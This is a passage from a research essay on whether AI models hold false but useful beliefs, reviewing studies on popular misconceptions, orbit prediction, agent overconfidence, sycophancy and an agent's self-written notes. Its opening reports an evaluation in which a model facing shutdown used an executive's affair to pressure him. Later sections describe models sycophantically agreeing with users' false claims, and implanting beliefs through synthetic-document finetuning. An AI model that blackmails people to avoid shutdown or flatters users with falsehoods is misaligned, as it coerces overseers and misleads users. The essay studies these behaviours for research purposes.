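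Sutradhar and Roger have not yet obtained this benefit with their method. They put a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B in a fictional office, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It used the affair to pressure him in 13 of 120 trials. When the marked part of its prompt included the false claim that the situation was real, it did so in 8 of 120, which isn't a clear difference. The model rarely called the situation a test even without that claim, so there was little suspicion to remove. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed what they told it about its situation.

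Researchers could use the same technique to test whether a false belief can help a model. They could finetune one copy of the model on documents claiming that hard problems of a certain kind usually have short solutions, and another on documents giving the true, lower rate. If the first copy solved more problems even when both searched for equally long, the false belief would have helped more than a bold policy with accurate beliefs could.

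## Suspected cases in models that were not trained to believe falsehoods

Developers rarely try to make a model believe something false. If ordinary models hold false but useful beliefs, those beliefs must come from the training text, the training rewards, or what the models read and write during use. Each of the five candidates below has to pass the five tests: the model believes the claim, the claim is false, removing the belief does harm, the benefit comes from the belief itself, and neither acceptance nor an action policy would do as well.

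### Popular misconceptions

Many people write that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, that ostriches bury their heads in sand, and that carrots greatly improve night vision. A model trained to predict text predicts better if it expects these claims. Suppose 60% of the web pages about the wall's visibility say you can see it from the Moon. A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.67. If it gave the answer a probability of only 0.05 because the claim is false, its average loss would be 1.82.

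A model lowers its loss by learning what people write, and it can do this without believing the myth. Suppose half of the pages come from careless sites, which always repeat the myth, and half from careful ones, which repeat it 20% of the time. A model that can tell the two apart reduces its loss to 0.25. Representing the truth could even help it predict what careful writers say, since they tend to agree with the truth.

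Researchers at Oxford University and OpenAI built TruthfulQA, the best-known test of such errors. According to *TriEval* (2026), the test's 817 questions draw on common misconceptions, where models are most likely to give confident false answers. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor. No razor is objectively best, but models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. In a later version of the test, which has 791 questions, models choose between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one.

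There is little evidence on how today's strongest models do. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports accuracies between 59% and 67% for five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these models are old and the paper uses its own scoring method. Multiple-choice scores can also be too high, because the correct answer to a question about a myth is usually a denial, and a model may recognise it by its style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues, for example by having a language model write false answers with a fixed number of negations and hedges.

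A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model holds a wrong belief. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers gave three models 128 false statements about each target fact. When asked about a city, the Llama model asserted the falsehood 17 times, but in ten of those cases its token probabilities favoured the true answer. A model that repeats a popular myth may also assign a higher probability to the truth.

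Some models probably do believe some myths, though the frontier models that Sokol and colleagues tested all began by rejecting the flat Earth. But even a myth that a model believes looks like an ordinary error, because knowing what people write would help the model predict text just as well. Researchers could check this by correcting the myth in a model and measuring its loss on ordinary web pages. If the model still knew which kinds of writers repeat the myth, its loss shouldn't rise.

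### Wrong rules that predict well

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go before Isaac Newton explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

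The researchers then trained the network further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law this force is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law to forecast orbits should learn to output the force easily, but its answers were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, a program searched for the equation that best described the network's answers on five different samples of solar systems. It found a different equation each time. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

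The five different equations suggest that the network had no general law of gravity. An absurd law that gave excellent forecasts would look like a useful false belief, but if the network had one, we would expect the search to find the same law in every sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb. The equations also describe the network after the extra training, and nothing shows that it used any of them to predict orbits.

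Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and tested with probes what it represented:

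| Past positions visible | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

The network given 100 positions had apparently learned Kepler's geometry, and the one given two had apparently learned Newton's force. The Kepler network made better long-range forecasts because noise affected it less.

Fitting ellipses is therefore useful, but it involves no falsehood, because in these simulations a single planet orbits a fixed sun and its path is exactly an ellipse. The ellipse describes the motion correctly, though it is less fundamental than Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they showed that the network encodes the ellipse but not that it uses it.

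Networks trained on the board game Othello provide a clearer case of false representation. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, yet the boards they output frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training rewarded only predictions of the next move, so it did not penalize these errors, but correcting them would not have made the predictions worse either. Perhaps a rough picture of the board takes up less of the network's capacity. In that case the benefit would come from the saved capacity, and the errors would be a by-product.

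A rule built into the weights could be a belief if the network could use it for different goals, but a rule that only turns past positions into the next position has one use. The extra training on forces tested roughly whether the network could put its rule to another use, and the network failed. If a network used one false law to forecast orbits, calculate forces and plan a spacecraft's route, that law would be a much better candidate for a belief.

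### Models that overrate their own chances

Before starting a task, a model can estimate how likely it is to succeed, and most estimates are too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% and achieved 22%. (An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal.) *Blind Spots* (2026) compares predicted and actual success on two sets of terminal tasks:

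| Model | Gap on the easier set | Gap on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rate fell. We would expect this from models that can't judge difficulty well, whether or not optimism helps them. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill are also poor guides to which kinds of task they will do well.

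*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether such estimates guide decisions. The researchers offered models nine contracts for programming tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that could perfectly predict its own success would average 50 cents per contract. Before each contract, the model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. It then estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept.

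All the models remained overconfident through all nine contracts, but their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their own ability. These estimates are therefore more likely to reflect beliefs than most stated confidence is, since they at least fit what the models do. The fit could be partly artificial, because the same prompt asked for the estimate and the decision, and a model may have kept the two consistent.

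Some models did better after experiencing failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions and earned about nothing. But Sonnet's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, so most of its gain came from a more cautious policy. The experiment shows that acting on optimistic estimates was costly, but it didn't test the effect of correcting the estimates while leaving the policy alone.

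Optimism could help a model that accepted only contracts it expected to complete, if success paid more than failure cost. As with the exam, this advantage depends on a rigid rule, because a model that adjusted its threshold to the payoffs would do as well with an accurate estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, success paid as much as failure cost, so the results don't show whether models make this adjustment. Earlier experiments in which models ignored the stated penalties suggest that many don't, so optimism could still be useful to some of them.

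Optimism may also keep an agent working on a task it would otherwise abandon, much as an inflated first estimate makes a simple learning program explore. The timing of the overconfidence counts against this as a full explanation. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before, during and after the task, and found overconfidence at every stage, even after the agent had finished and no longer needed to persist. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, on 500 longer programming tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, even though they had less work left to do.

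None of these studies found that optimism improved results, but none compared an agent given an accurate estimate with an optimistic copy under the same time limit. Models' assessments of their own ability therefore pass the test of falsity and plausibly the test of belief, but there is no evidence that they pass the others.

### Agreeing with a user's false claim

A model that normally says a bridge opened in 1934 may switch to 1931 when a user says she thinks that was the year. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traced it partly to human raters, who tend to reward agreement. Agreeing would then be useful to the model in the sense that training selects for it. But a reward for agreement could change the model's answer without changing its credence.

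*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) labels its data on the assumption that the model's answer changes while its belief stays the same. The researchers asked a model science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its "true belief". They asked again after adding a short biography of a user with relevant expertise who preferred a particular answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. But the model may have changed its belief, as a student might on hearing that a mathematician disagrees with her.

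Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to distinguish agreeing to please the user from updating on a claim in the prompt. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. In one condition they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. If models agree just to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. But the false claim shifted their answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers had checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information.

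This is good evidence that the model isn't just performing for the user. It is weaker evidence that the model's credence changed, because training may have produced a habit of agreeing even without an audience.

Other results fit a change of credence better. Models followed the false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and the higher the source's stated record of accuracy, the more often they followed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source. A habit of pleasing users wouldn't explain this pattern. But an unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so users had some extra influence.

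*Not One Belief* suggests a simpler mechanism for part of the effect. It separates the user's disagreement from the answer the user offers, and finds that for short factual questions the offered answer accounts for almost all of the effect. Mentioning 1931 may just make the token "1931" more likely. But copying alone can't explain why the stated reliability of the source matters.

To detect changes too small to alter the answer, Shapira and colleagues also measured log-odds in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose the user's remark lowers a model's probability for 1934 from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises its probability for 1931 from 0.2 to 0.4. The model still answers 1934, but the log-odds of 1931 have risen from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The user's false claims shifted the log-odds as well as the answers. So the claims changed something more graded than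 whether the model politely agreed, but answer probabilities aren't credences, and the researchers didn't test whether the new answer carried over to other tasks.

They then looked for the weights responsible. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, that is, how much less likely those answers would become. The estimate is

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

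where ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.2 and the rate is −3, removing it should increase the loss by about 0.6. The researchers set aside weights that mattered for ordinary answers and zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring ones among the rest, about one in ten million.

Both models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and with new wording, and their general performance changed little. But they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources when their first answer was wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70–85% of them, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights.

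The frontier models showed a similar connection. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions in this comparison, so Opus also rejected some correct suggestions.

The ability to learn from what people say is clearly useful, and false agreement may be one of its by-products, as false alarms are with a smoke detector. Zeroing the weights did harm because it damaged this general ability, so the harm doesn't show whether any particular false belief was useful. And if raters reward agreement, they would have approved just as much if the model had agreed with a different falsehood, or had said "you're right" without changing its credence.

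### An agent's false note about towers

When an agent writes its own notes, researchers can read and delete some of what it has learned. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, with blocks to stack, a rock to throw and hills to climb. They told each copy to be curious but gave it no task. Each copy spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost everything in its context except its files, which included one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

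The researchers then gave each experienced agent four goals, with one hour for each, and compared its results with those of new agents, whose files were empty. The model's weights were the same for both groups, so any difference between them had to come from the files. Experience mostly helped. On average, experienced agents got 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new agents. But when the goal was to build the tallest tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

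Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had falsely claimed in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers deleted every mention of this claim from both files, then ran the original and edited agents five times each on all four goals. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

They also deleted true beliefs. Agent 2 knew that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks, and the island starts with only enough blocks for two five-block towers. Without this belief, it built two such towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals didn't change. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies higher if the agent throws it while jumping. Without this belief, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point, but it did better at getting many objects up there, probably because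 it went back to carrying and placing them. Whether a belief is useful therefore always depends on the task, since a true belief can hurt performance on a task and a false one might improve it.

If we judge the whole system, as Shanahan recommends, the note can reasonably be called a belief, even though it is a line in a text file. It represented something about the island as true and guided what the agent did when nobody was rewarding it for following the note. Agents also revised their notes when they found evidence against them. One agent had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, but it tried again at a greater height and then used the rock to climb to a point it hadn't been able to reach. Still, an agent might follow its file as it would follow an instruction, without the network representing the content as true. Asking Agent 7 to predict what would happen if it placed a block, or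 to bet on the result, would help show whether the network represents the note as true.

The researchers picked three agents and tested each deletion on four goals. That made 12 comparisons, enough for one to look significant by chance. Each comparison had five edited runs and five original runs, which gives 25 pairs of one edited and one original run. If there are no ties, the statistical test reaches the usual threshold only if at least 23 of those pairs favour the same side. A significant result therefore required a large and consistent difference, but it applies only to one agent and one note.

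### Why deletion is the best test

Neither calibration nor probes measure whether an error helps. Deleting a belief and measuring performance again comes closest, because it avoids the hidden differences that weaken comparisons such as the AIDS study. Agent 7, for example, had the same weights, goal and island in both conditions, and almost the same notes.

Deletion alone leaves the agent ignorant, and it may then discover the truth or make a new mistake. A full test would need several versions of the note. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the island resets after 50 minutes instead of 60, and it does well because it finishes its towers with time to spare. Researchers could run it with each of these files:

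- the original note
- no note about the time
- a correct note that gives 60 minutes
- a correct note with the added advice to finish within 50 minutes
- an unrelated false note that would also make it hurry, such as a warning that the blocks vanish after 50 minutes

If the agent did worse with the correct note than with the original one, the false belief was helping. If the added advice brought its score back up, an action policy would work as well as the false belief. If the warning about vanishing blocks also worked as well, the agent benefited from hurrying, whatever its reason. In this example, both the advice and the warning would probably work as well as the falsehood. But the experiment could also reveal a real case, in which only the original falsehood worked.

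Doing this for a belief in a model's weights is much harder, because nobody can search a network for a sentence and delete it. An edit would need the same checks as steering to show that it had changed the belief, not just what the model states, and had changed little else. Shapira and colleagues made several such checks, including random edits of a similar size, but they removed a general tendency to defer rather than a belief about a particular fact.

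Training on synthetic documents may be a better tool, since it can correct a belief as well as implant one. Qwen3.5-9B's overestimate of its own success would make a good first case. Researchers could train one copy on documents that report its true success rates, another on as many documents about unrelated facts, and a third on the true rates together with advice to keep trying when the odds are poor. All three would then get the same tasks and the same time. If the first copy solved fewer tasks than the second, and the third did too despite the advice, the model's optimism would be the first false but useful belief demonstrated in a model's weights.

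The table compares the five candidates on the current evidence.

| Candidate | Believed? | False? | Does removing it do harm? | Does the benefit come from the belief? | Would acceptance or a policy do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | Unclear, and strong models reject at least some | Yes | Untested | Probably not, since a record of what people write is enough | Probably |
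| Wrong rules for orbits | Probably not, since the rules don't carry over to new tasks | The force equations are, but the ellipses aren't | Untested | No evidence that it does | Unclear, since there may be no belief to replace |
| Overrated chances of success | Plausibly, since the estimates fit the decisions | Yes, on average | No sign of it, and more caution raised profits | Only if the model's decision rule is rigid | Yes, if the model can adjust its rule |
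| Agreement with a user's false claim | Perhaps, within one conversation | Yes | Untested for single beliefs, though removing the general tendency does harm | No, since any claim the user made would earn the same approval | Yes, agreeing aloud would be enough |
| Agent 7's note about throwing blocks | Plausibly, if we count the agent's files as part of it | Yes | No, its towers got taller | There was no benefit on the goals tested | Nothing to replace |
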